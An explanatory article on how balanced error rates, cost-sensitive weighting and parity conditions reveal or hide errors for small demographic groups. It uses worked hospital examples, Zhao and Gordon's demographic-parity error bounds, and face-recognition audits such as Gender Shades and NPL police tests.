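# Balanced error rates and cost-sensitive losses for predictors used on demographic groups of unequal size

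## Groups, error rates and two meanings of "balanced"

Balanced error rates and cost-sensitive losses are ways of weighting a predictor's mistakes unequally. The ordinary error rate is the share of people for whom a predictor is wrong. It averages over people, so small demographic groups and rare outcomes have little influence on it. A balanced error rate instead averages over groups or over outcomes. A cost-sensitive loss assigns explicit weights to mistakes according to their type, the person's group, or both. Either can be used to evaluate a finished predictor or to train a new one. Researchers often use the same words for different quantities, so readers need to know what a reported "balanced error rate" averages over to interpret it.

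### Counting errors in two groups

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will return within a month of discharge. A binary predictor answers yes or no for each patient. Many predictors first compute a risk between 0 and 1 and answer yes above some threshold. Yes is the positive prediction and returning is a positive outcome, though "positive" does not mean good. A false positive is a yes for a patient who does not return, and a false negative is a no for a patient who does. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people with a negative outcome. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people with a positive outcome. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome.

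Here are made-up counts for 1,000 patients in two groups.

| | Majority (group 0) | Minority (group 1) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Come back (positive) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Stay away (negative) | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| False negatives | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| False positives | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| All errors | 64 | 26 | 90 |
| Base rate | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
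| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate | 8% | 13% | 9% |

Write α for the minority's share of the population, 0.2 in the table. The group error is the error rate among the members of one group: e0 = 64/800 = 8% for the majority and e1 = 26/200 = 13% for the minority. The overall error is the error rate over everyone, and it equals the group errors weighted by group size:

overall error = (1 − α)e0 + αe1 = 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 13% = 9%.

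A predictor is group-aware if it takes group membership as an input and group-blind if it does not. Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that a group-blind predictor's inputs may still correlate with membership, so the two groups can still differ in the inputs the predictor receives.

### Two meanings of "joint error"

Some papers add the group errors without weighting them by group size. In the table, the sum e0 + e1 is 21%. This is not the share of any population, since the sum would be 200% for a predictor that was wrong about everybody.

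Zhao and Gordon call this sum the "joint error" and contrast it with the overall error. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) uses "joint error" to mean the overall error. The switch is easy to miss because the two papers share an author and make closely related arguments, though the later one is about predicting numbers rather than yes-or-no outcomes. The hospital's "joint error" would be 21% by the first paper's definition and 9% by the second's.

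The symbol α also changes meaning, from the share of group 1 in Zhao and Gordon to the share of group 0 in Zhao.

The two quantities differ in an experiment by Zhao and Gordon, who trained an ordinary neural network on the Adult dataset, a set of records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Men made up 67.3% of the records. The network's overall error was 15.7%, while the sum of its group errors was 27.5% and the difference between them was 11.5 percentage points. The group errors were therefore 19.5% and 8%. The higher error must belong to the men, because 0.673 × 19.5% + 0.327 × 8% gives the overall error of 15.7%. The majority has the worse predictions in this case, so "minority" in this setting describes only a group's size, not the quality of its predictions.

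### Two meanings of "balanced error rate"

Zhao defines the balanced error rate as the unweighted average of the group errors, (e0 + e1)/2, and proposes it for high-stakes uses because the overall error depends on group sizes. "Group-balanced error" is a less ambiguous name. For the hospital, it is (8% + 13%)/2 = 10.5%.

In most of machine learning, the same phrase refers to an average over outcomes. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, give the usual formula, (false negative rate + false positive rate)/2, and note that it is a rescaled special case of a cost-sensitive loss. For the hospital, this outcome-balanced error is (25% + 5%)/2 = 15%. One can compute it without knowing anyone's demographic group. The common Python library scikit-learn follows this convention. Its function *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* averages recall, the share of a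 class that the predictor labels correctly, over the outcome classes. One minus that score is the outcome-balanced error.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, also use "balanced error rate" for errors on the two outcomes, but they add the two rates instead of averaging them, which would give 30% for the hospital. The same 90 mistakes therefore yield a "balanced error rate" of 10.5%, 15% or 30%, depending on the paper.

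The group-balanced and outcome-balanced errors are built the same way. In *Balanced error rate*, a lecture note, Hsu (2023) splits a population into two subgroups by any yes-or-no attribute A and weights each person by ½ divided by the share of people with the same value of A. Each subgroup then carries half of the total weight, whatever its size. The weighted error is the group-balanced error if A is membership in a demographic group, and the outcome-balanced error if A is the outcome itself. When the groups are the same size, the group-balanced error equals the overall error. Similarly, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that when positives and negatives are equally common, minimizing the outcome-balanced error is the same problem as minimizing the ordinary error.

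The two averages can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold, so the predictor answers yes more often. In each group, it now misses only 15% of returning patients but gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. The majority has 18 false negatives and 68 false positives, and the minority has 12 of each, so the group errors become 10.75% and 12%. The outcome-balanced error falls from 15% to 12.5%, while the group-balanced error rises from 10.5% to about 11.4%. Two analysts could therefore both report the "balanced error rate" and disagree about whether the new threshold is an improvement.

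Some papers avoid the clash by giving the two averages different names. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of training methods, reserves "balanced accuracy" for the average over outcome classes and uses "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers from each subgroup. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) combines the two ideas by computing balanced accuracy over outcomes within each demographic group and reporting the lowest value. For the hospital's original predictor, both groups have a balanced accuracy of 85%, so the lowest value is also 85%.

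The phrase "balanced error rate" can also describe errors in predicting a person's group rather than the outcome. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) asked whether a person's group can be predicted from their data. Their balanced error rate is the error rate in guessing group membership, averaged with equal weight on each group. A low value warns that decisions made from those data could differ sharply between groups. In the hospital example, each yes can be treated as a guess that the patient belongs to the minority, and each no as a guess that they belong to the majority. The guess is wrong for 15.5% of the majority (124 of 800 receive a yes) and 67% of the minority (134 of 200 receive a no), which averages to about 41%. Random guessing would give 50%.

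### Three kinds of imbalance

Each kind of balancing addresses a particular scarcity in the data. A group may have few members, positive outcomes may be rare in the whole population, or they may be rare within one group, even a large one.

Group size and outcome frequency vary independently. Yang and colleagues measured the imbalance in both across ten datasets by subtracting the share of the least common value from the share of the most common. In MIMICNotes, a set of hospital notes for predicting whether a patient will die, the difference was 0.14 for gender and 0.81 for the outcome, so the genders split about 57 to 43 and the outcomes about 90 to 10. Averaging over genders would change little in this dataset. In MultiNLI, a language dataset with three outcome classes, averaging over outcomes would change almost nothing because the classes differ by 0.001, but one of the two attribute values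 covers about 93% of the examples.

A label can be rare within a group even when the group is large and the label is more common in the data as a whole. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train predictors of hair colour. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives its composition as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Men are 42% of the data and blond people are 15%, but only about one man in forty is blond, compared with about a quarter of the women. A predictor that never labels a man blond and makes no other mistakes has a group error of only 2.4% for men, because so few men are blond, but its false negative rate for men is 100%.

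In much work on robustness, including *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), a "group" is a combination of an outcome class and an attribute, so blond men are a group but men are not. The worst-group error, which is the largest of the group errors, depends on this definition. For the predictor just described, it is 2.4% if the groups are men and women, and 100% if they are the four combinations. The same paper found that large class imbalance and large group imbalance occurred together in four common benchmark datasets, including CelebA, which makes it hard to tell from those benchmarks alone which imbalance a method has corrected.

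### Parity conditions and calibration

The measures so far reduce a predictor's mistakes to one number. Parity conditions instead require a rate to be the same across groups. Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers usually report the difference, or gap.

Demographic parity requires that all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The hospital's original predictor makes positive predictions for 15.5% of the majority and 33% of the minority, so it violates this requirement. A perfect predictor would violate it too, with rates of 15% and 40%, because demographic parity does not depend on actual outcomes.

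Accuracy parity requires equal group errors, e0 = e1. A perfect predictor satisfies this condition because both of its group errors are zero. The error gap is the difference between the group errors, which is 5 percentage points for the hospital.

Equalized odds requires that all groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The hospital's predictor meets it exactly, with 5% and 25% in both groups. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call equalized odds strictly stronger than equal accuracy, because equal accuracy permits quite different kinds of mistake in different groups. They are right about the mistakes: if 10% of one group receive false positives and 10% of another receive false negatives, with no other errors, accuracy parity holds and equalized odds does not. But equalized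 odds does not guarantee accuracy parity either, as the hospital shows. Zhao and colleagues derive the exact relation. When equalized odds holds,

error gap = difference in base rates × |false positive rate − false negative rate|.

For the hospital this is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, the 5 points in the table. The predictor's miss rate is higher than its false alarm rate, and a larger share of minority patients return. The gap closes if the two groups have equal base rates or if the miss and false alarm rates are equal.

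Calibration applies to predicted risks rather than to yes-or-no answers. A predictor is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives risk r, a fraction r have the outcome. Calibration over the whole population does not imply calibration within each group. For example, a predictor might give a risk of 0.3 to 80 majority patients and 20 minority patients. If 20 of the majority patients and 10 of the minority patients come back, the total is 30 out of 100, as predicted, but the true rates are 25% in the majority and 50% in the minority.

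*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares this kind of miscalibration with "imbalance", a second disparity in risk scores. Scores are miscalibrated across groups when group membership still predicts the outcome among people with the same score, and imbalanced when membership still predicts the score among people with the same outcome. Balance in this sense is the risk-score counterpart of equalized odds and is unrelated to averaging errors. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that, when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both calibration within groups and equality of error rates between them.

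## How overall error hides a small group's error

The overall error, (1 − α)e0 + αe1, can stay low while a small group's error is very high. The formula follows from counting: among n people, the predictor makes (1 − α)n × e0 mistakes about the majority and αn × e1 about the minority, and dividing the total by n gives the overall error. Neither term can be negative, so αe1 is at most the overall error. An error rate cannot exceed 1 either, and therefore

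e1 ≤ min(1, overall error / α).

A predictor with an overall error of 5% can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, if it is right about everyone else. The table gives the highest possible minority error for other overall errors and group shares.

| Overall error | α = 20% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
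| 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The overall error is much more informative about the majority than about the minority. If the overall error and α are both 5%, the majority's error cannot exceed 5%/95%, or about 5.3%. In general, the overall error differs from the majority's error by α(e1 − e0) and from the minority's by (1 − α)(e1 − e0). When α is 5%, the overall error is therefore nineteen times closer to the majority's error than to the minority's.

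The limit on e1 assumes the worst case, in which the predictor makes no mistakes about the majority. Real predictors do make some, and a lower bound on the majority's error gives a tighter limit. Suppose the overall error and α are both 5% and the majority's error is at least 4%. Mistakes about the majority then account for at least 3.8 of the 5 percentage points of overall error. That leaves at most 1.2 points for the minority, so e1 is at most 1.2/5, or 24%.

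### Choosing between two predictors

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to the minority.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Majority error (e0) | 4% | 6% |
| Minority error (e1) | 40% | 12% |
| Mistakes about the majority (9,500 people) | 380 | 570 |
| Mistakes about the minority (500 people) | 200 | 60 |
| All mistakes | 580 | 630 |
| Overall error | 5.8% | 6.3% |

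A developer who ranks models by overall error chooses P, because moving from P to Q would add 190 mistakes about the majority and remove only 140 about the minority. The move would raise the majority's error rate from 4% to 6% but lower the minority's from 40% to 12%.

If every mistake does the same harm, P does less harm in total, so it is not obviously the wrong choice. Preferring Q requires a further premise, such as that it matters how mistakes are spread over people, or that a model with a 40% error rate is of no use to the group concerned. But a developer who sees only the overall error rates, 5.8% and 6.3%, has no reason to ask whether Q is better. Both rates exceed the minority's 5% share, so each is compatible with any minority error from 0% to 100%.

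The ranking also depends on the minority's share of the population, α. P's overall error is 4 + 36α percent, and Q's is 6 + 6α percent. The two are equal when α is one fifteenth, or about 6.7%. If the minority made up 10% of the population, the same models would have overall errors of 7.6% for P and 6.6% for Q, and the developer would choose Q.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates people's ages from photographs. The ranking of these algorithms similarly changes with demographics and with the weight given to different ages, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

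### The error that demographic parity forces

P and Q are invented, and nothing so far implies that any group must have a high error. Zhao and Gordon proved that some group must, if a predictor satisfies demographic parity and the groups have different base rates. Their theorem puts a floor under the sum of group errors:

e0 + e1 ≥ difference in base rates.

The proof takes three steps. The two groups have base rates b0 and b1, and the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction are s0 and s1.

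1. Within a group, b − s equals the share of members with false negatives minus the share with false positives, because correct predictions cancel out. The group error is the sum of the same two shares. A difference between two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, so |b − s| ≤ e in each group.
2. The distance from b0 to b1 is no longer than a route that passes through s0 and s1: |b0 − b1| ≤ |b0 − s0| + |s0 − s1| + |s1 − b1|.
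3. Demographic parity means that s0 = s1, so the middle term is zero. By step 1, the other two terms are at most e0 and e1. Hence |b0 − b1| ≤ e0 + e1.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the predictor works. It applies to group-aware and group-blind predictors, and equally to a human decision-maker.

In the hospital example, the base rates are 15% and 40%, so any predictor that satisfies demographic parity has group errors that add up to at least 25%. The hospital's original predictor did not satisfy parity, and its group errors added up to 21%. Achieving parity would therefore raise the sum by at least 4 percentage points, and at least one group would have an error of 12.5% or more.

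If parity holds only approximately, the middle term in step 2 stays, and the floor drops by the remaining gap in positive prediction rates. The floor cannot be raised in general. Zhao and Gordon give the extreme case where everyone in one group has a positive outcome and nobody in the other does. A predictor that always predicts a positive outcome satisfies demographic parity, and its error rates of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second sum to exactly the floor of 1.

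The theorem requires error to increase only when the existing sum of the group errors is below the floor. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult census data, the sum was already above it. 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so the floor was 19.7%, while the ordinary network's group errors added up to 27.5%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out achieving demographic parity in this experiment without increasing that sum.

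It did have a drawback in practice. Zhao and Gordon trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and they penalised the first network when the predictions were correct. The results for two penalty strengths follow, with group errors calculated from the published sums and differences.

| | No penalty | Penalty 5 | Penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
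| Gap in positive prediction rates | 18.9 points | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Overall error | 15.7% | 16.6% | 20.1% |
| Sum of group errors | 27.5% | 29.5% | 36.0% |
| Men's error (67.3% of records) | 19.5% | about 20.1% | 23.6% |
| Women's error (32.7% of records) | 8.0% | about 9.5% | 12.4% |

At the middle setting, most of the gap in positive predictions disappeared, while overall error rose by less than one point. Error rose by about 1.5 points for women, the smaller group, and by about 0.6 points for men. At the highest setting, the increases were nearly equal, at 4.4 and 4.1 points, but the gap in positive predictions barely narrowed further. The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the theory's lower bound on error is well below the measured errors, so it cannot explain why the errors rose.

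### The same floor for numerical predictions

Zhao extended the theorem to predictors of numerical outcomes, such as test scores. Demographic parity then requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups, and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of actual outcomes replaces the difference in base rates.

The Wasserstein distance between two groups' score distributions is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Matching scores by rank, lowest to lowest and highest to highest, gives this minimum. If the majority's scores are split equally among 50, 60 and 70 and the minority's among 40, 50 and 60, every score moves by 10, so the distance is 10.

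Zhao's proof works like the one for yes-or-no predictions. Within each group, the distance between outcomes and predictions is the smallest average gap that any way of pairing them can achieve. Pairing each person's outcome with their own prediction is one such way, and its average gap is the group's average error, so the distance is at most that error. Since the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, e0 + e1 is at least the distance between the two groups' outcomes.

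For yes-or-no outcomes coded as 1 and 0, the distance equals the difference in base rates, so the result is the same as the earlier theorem. For numeric outcomes, the distance is at least the difference in means and can be larger. Suppose everyone in the majority scores 50, while half of the minority score 40 and half score 60. The means are equal, but the distance is 10. A predictor that gives everyone 50 satisfies parity and makes no error on the majority, but is off by 10 for every member of the minority.

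### What is left of the floor in the overall error

Both theorems concern the sum of group errors. Zhao also derived a floor for the overall error, and it is far lower. Write D for the difference in base rates or the Wasserstein distance. Because the minority's share α is at most one half, 1 − α is at least α, and so

overall error = (1 − α)e0 + αe1 ≥ α(e0 + e1) ≥ αD.

The minimum overall error is the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates multiplied by the smaller group's share, α. If the base rates differ by 0.3 and α = 5%, the group error rates must add up to at least 0.30, but the overall error need only be 0.015.

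A predictor can reach that minimum in a population of 9,500 majority members with a base rate of 20% and 500 minority members with a base rate of 50%. Suppose it is right about everyone in the majority, and so gives a positive prediction to 20% of them. To satisfy demographic parity, it must also give positive predictions to 20% of the minority, which is 100 people. Even if all 100 are correct, it misses the other 150 minority members with a positive outcome. The error rate is then 30% for the minority, zero for the majority, and 150/10,000, or 1.5%, overall.

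Suppose instead that the predictor is right about everyone in the minority and predicts positive for half of the majority. It then makes 2,850 false positives, and the overall error is 28.5%. The sum of group errors is 0.30 in both cases. A developer who requires demographic parity and then minimises overall error will prefer the predictor that puts the whole loss on the minority, and the overall error will then conceal that loss.

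Zhao concludes that when overall accuracy hardly drops in an unbalanced population, the minority's accuracy suffers. The bound shows that this can happen, and the example shows why it may give the lowest overall error, but neither shows that it always happens. In Zhao's own experiment, on the Law School dataset from a study of bar passage, neural networks came much closer to parity with almost no increase in either group's error. The largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048. The sum of the group errors stayed at 0.069, the overall error rose from 0.034 to 0.035, and the difference between the group errors fell from 0.011 to 0.006. Zhao trained these networks on the group-balanced error, so the experiment does not show what minimising the overall error would have done.

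Noise in the data also weakens the guarantee. When even the best possible predictor makes mistakes, Zhao's bound on the additional error subtracts twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable errors. If outcomes are hard to predict, the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative.

One step in Zhao's paper needs a correction, though the conclusion survives it. The paper measures error by averaging the p-th power of each person's error and taking the p-th root, so p = 1 gives the mean absolute error and p = 2 the root mean squared error. It then writes the overall error as (1 − α)e0 + αe1 for every p. That is exact only for p = 1. For larger p, the powers average and the errors themselves do not:

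(overall error)^p = (1 − α)e0^p + αe1^p.

With α = 5% and root mean squared errors of 1 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, Zhao's formula gives 1.45, while the true overall error is √5.95, or about 2.4. The lower bound αD still holds. Because raising to the p-th power is convex, the p-th root of an average of p-th powers is never smaller than the plain average, so the true overall error is at least as large as Zhao's expression, and therefore at least αD.

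For p = 2 the floor can be raised. Minimising (1 − α)e0² + αe1² subject to e0 + e1 = D gives e0 = αD and e1 = (1 − α)D, so the lowest overall root mean squared error is D√(α(1 − α)). This matches an exact formula for group-aware predictors by Chzhen and colleagues, which Zhao quotes. With D = 0.3 and α = 5%, the floor is about 0.065 instead of 0.015. Squaring gives large errors more influence, so a small group's bad predictions show more clearly in a root mean squared error than in a mean absolute error. Even at this minimum, the minority's error is 0.285 and the majority's is 0.015.

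### Overall and group errors in face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports the best-known measured case, a 2017 audit of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the countries to get similar numbers of women and men and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and a dermatologist assigned the skin types. Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women, they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%.

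The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of predictions of a given label that are wrong. But the figures fit the ordinary error rate within each group, because the average of the four group figures, weighted by group size, equals the overall error for both Microsoft and IBM.

The test set had an unusually even mix of groups, so its overall errors were fairly high and gave some warning. IJB-A, an older benchmark of photographs that NIST released in 2015, would have given less warning because it was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. The last row of the table applies the measured group errors to that mix.

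| | Share of parliament photos | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Overall, parliament mix | | | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Overall, IJB-A mix | | | 2.2% | 5.1% |

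Both overall errors fall by more than half, although no group's error has changed. The recalculation shows only the effect of changing the mix of groups. It does not predict scores on IJB-A, whose photographs are less uniform than official portraits and probably harder to classify.

Photograph quality might have explained some of the disparity, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were more consistent. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

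NIST now compares error rates by group in its tests of face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The false match table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall rate of false matches is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. Because this rate is the same for every algorithm, it cannot distinguish them. The table lists the lowest and highest rates across regions of birth, age groups and sexes, and the ratio between them. NIST notes that differences in false matches occur even with good photographs and can arise when a group is scarce in the training data, while missed matches depend strongly on image quality. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained in the latest round.

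How much an overall error rate can hide about a small group depends on which error it measures, as British police tests show. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec algorithm that officers used to search the Police National Database for faces from crime scenes. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database, the correct person came first 3,510 times, or 99.91%. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test put the figure at "over 99%". With only three failures in total, even a small group's failure rate must have been low unless the group accounted for very few searches. Black women made up 15% of the 401 volunteers, and if they also accounted for 15% of the searches, their failure rate was at most about 0.6%, even if all three failures were theirs.

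The results were different for people who were not in the database, for whom any match is false. When the laboratory set the similarity score required for a match at 0.8, 0.04% of searches with white faces returned a false match, compared with 4.0% with Asian faces and 5.5% with Black faces. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Weighting the published rates for women and men by their numbers among the volunteers gives an overall rate of about 2.7%, and Black women account for more than half of it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the algorithm then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database: 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black subjects.

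The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match does not directly harm the person in the search image. The risk falls on people in the database, because members of some groups are more likely to appear on a list of candidates. Trained operators and investigating officers check those lists. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm that, according to the *Summary*, can run at settings without significant demographic variation.

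The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a newer official test, found smaller differences. It examined software that compares passers-by with a watchlist, using video of the same 401 volunteers walking past police cameras. At a threshold used in some police deployments, the software recognised 89% of the people on the list. The rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the overall rate of false alerts was about 1 in 5,700. Even with a list ten times as long, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, too few to compare groups. At a slightly lower threshold, the differences in false alerts became significant, and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000, the maximum that police guidance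 suggests.

The limit on e1 shows how low the overall rate must be to guarantee that a small group meets that standard. With an overall rate of 1 in 5,700, a group that makes up 5% of passers-by could have a rate as high as 1 in 285. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, the laboratory puts the overall rate at about 1 in 57,000, so the same group's rate could be at most 1 in 2,850. That is within the guidance however the false alerts are distributed.

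## The group-balanced error rate and what it counts

An overall error rate guarantees little about a small group unless it is very low. Zhao therefore proposed the group-balanced error, (e0 + e1)/2, for high-stakes uses. Zhao's theorem implies that, under demographic parity, the overall error is at least αD, where α is the minority's share and D is the difference in base rates. This bound shrinks with the minority's share, but the group-balanced error is at least D/2 whatever the sizes of the groups. With D = 0.3 and α = 5%, the two bounds are 1.5% and 15%.

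The group-balanced error also limits the error in each group, even without a parity requirement. Neither group error can be negative, so each is at most twice their average. If the group-balanced error is 5%, neither group's error can exceed 10%. An overall error of 5% gives no such guarantee, because the predictor could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

### Two other ways to compute it

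The group-balanced error is the overall error of a population in which the groups are the same size, because setting α = ½ in (1 − α)e0 + αe1 gives (e0 + e1)/2. This holds only if the group errors stay the same when the mix changes. To ensure this, Hsu explicitly requires that the people within each group have the same distribution of inputs and outcomes in both populations. A hospital that evened out its groups by admitting minority patients from another town might not meet this requirement.

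Weighting each mistake in the real population by ½/P(group) gives the same number, because the group sizes cancel:

(1 − α) × ½/(1 − α) × e0 + α × ½/α × e1 = (e0 + e1)/2.

In the hospital example, where the minority's share is 20%, the weights are 0.625 for a majority patient and 2.5 for a minority patient. The 64 majority mistakes count as 40 and the 26 minority mistakes as 65, for a total of 105 weighted mistakes per 1,000 patients, or 10.5%. Zhao uses the weights 1/P(group), without the ½, which gives the sum of the group error rates instead of their average and ranks predictors the same way.

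The balanced error and the weighted loss are equivalent only for p = 1, the mean absolute error, although Zhao presents them as equivalent for every p. For larger p, the weighted loss averages the p-th powers of the two groups' root errors, ½e0^p + ½e1^p, and its p-th root exceeds Zhao's balanced error, ½e0 + ½e1, unless e0 and e1 are equal. This difference can reverse the ranking of two predictors. For example, if one has root mean squared errors of 1 and 10 in the two groups and the other has 6 in both, the first has the lower balanced error, 5.5 against 6, but the root of its weighted loss is higher, √50.5 (about 7.1) against 6.

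### The Law School experiment

Zhao's Law School experiment used the records of 1,823 students, with gender as the group and undergraduate grade average as the quantity to predict. Zhao trained each network to minimise the group-balanced error plus a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal representations of the two groups. Zhao varied the penalty's strength and ran each setting five times. The group-balanced errors below are half the published sums.

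| Penalty | Overall error | Group-balanced error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.0345 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.0335 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.0295 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0335 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0345 | 0.006 |

At a penalty of 1, the errors were lower than with no penalty and the gap was unchanged. Zhao conjectures that the errors fell because of a side effect of the training procedure, which clips the network's weights.

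Every row uses the same group weighting, so the table shows the effect of the penalty, not of the balancing. A comparison with networks trained on the overall error would probably have shown little effect of balancing in these data, because the two groups were close in size. The smaller group made up 45.2% of the records, so balancing counts its errors only about 1.2 times as heavily as the other group's, and the overall and group-balanced errors are almost equal in every row.

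### How many majority mistakes one minority mistake is worth

Balancing matters much more when the minority is small. In the previous section's comparison, model P had error rates of 4% for the majority and 40% for the minority, while model Q had 6% and 12%. P had the lower overall error, but its group-balanced error is 22%, compared with 9% for Q.

The reversal comes from the relative weight, the number of majority mistakes a measure accepts in order to avoid one minority mistake. In a population of n people, an extra mistake about the majority raises e0 by 1/((1 − α)n), and avoiding a mistake about the minority lowers e1 by 1/(αn). The group-balanced error takes half of each change, so the relative weight is the ratio

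(1/(αn)) / (1/((1 − α)n)) = (1 − α)/α.

For P and Q, α is 5% and the relative weight is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The overall error always has a relative weight of 1.

Moving from P to Q adds 190 majority mistakes and avoids 140 minority ones, or about 1.36 added for each one avoided. Q is therefore preferable if a minority mistake is given more than about 1.36 times the weight of a majority mistake, which is far below the group-balanced error's 19. Someone who thinks the group-balanced error weights minority mistakes too heavily can still have good reason to prefer Q.

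A weight of 19 also leads to choices that are harder to defend. Suppose a model R is right about all 500 members of the minority and wrong about 1,570 of the 9,500 members of the majority. R makes 1,000 more mistakes than Q on the majority and 60 fewer on the minority, or 16.7 added for each one avoided. Because that is under 19, R has the better group-balanced error, 8.3% against 9%, although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes overall.

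The relative weight depends only on group sizes. It is 4 when the minority is 20% of the population and 99 when it is 1%, so two hospitals serving towns with different minority shares would weight the same misdiagnosis differently. The weight also changes when analysts redraw group boundaries, because this changes the group sizes. If they split a 5% minority into two groups of 2.5% and average over three groups, the relative weight of each mistake about its members doubles from 19 to 38.

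### What the average still hides

Models with different error rates in each group can have the same group-balanced error. For example, model S, with errors of 5% and 35% in the two groups, and model T, with errors of 20% in both, each have a group-balanced error of 20%. The worst-group error and the error gap differ between S and T. The table gives all four measures for the five models, with a minority share of 5%.

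| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Group-balanced error | Worst-group error | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 40% | **5.8%** | 22% | 40% | 36 |
| Q | 6% | 12% | 6.3% | 9% | **12%** | 6 |
| R | 16.5% | 0% | 15.7% | **8.3%** | 16.5% | 16.5 |
| S | 5% | 35% | 6.5% | 20% | 35% | 30 |
| T | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | **0** |

Each measure selects a different model (in bold). T is the strangest choice of the four, because Q has a lower error in both groups. The error gap does not measure how high the errors are, so a model that is wrong about everyone would tie with T on this measure.

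None of the four measures can reveal a high error within a subgroup of a group. Q makes 60 mistakes about the 500 members of the minority. These could be 18 mistakes about 450 people, an error of 4%, and 42 mistakes about the other 50, an error of 84%. Just as a group's error is limited by the overall error, a subgroup's error can be as high as its group's error divided by the subgroup's share of the group.

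Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, measured the same effect for averages over outcomes. They built yes-or-no prediction tasks from 16 datasets so that the rarer outcome combined several subgroups, each half the size of the one before. They compared balanced accuracy on the full test data with balanced accuracy when only one of those subgroups represented the rarer outcome. Across the datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.970 for the largest subgroup and 0.555 for the smallest. Weighting the subgroups equally changed the correlations to 0.883 and 0.688. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation for the smallest subgroup, because some of these subgroups had very few members. In one dataset, the rarer outcome had only three members across all its subgroups. The arithmetic is the same for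 demographic groups, but the subgroups in this study were categories such as letters of the alphabet and grades of wine.

### Minimising the worst-group error

In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) argue for judging a predictor by its worst-served group. They require the predictor to be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other available predictor is at least as good for every group and better for one. They call this "no unnecessary harm". Among the efficient predictors, they choose the one with the lowest error on its worst-served group.

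The first part is necessary because the worst-group error alone leaves ties. Errors of 6% and 12% have the same worst-group error as 12% and 12%, but efficiency rules out the second pair if the first is available.

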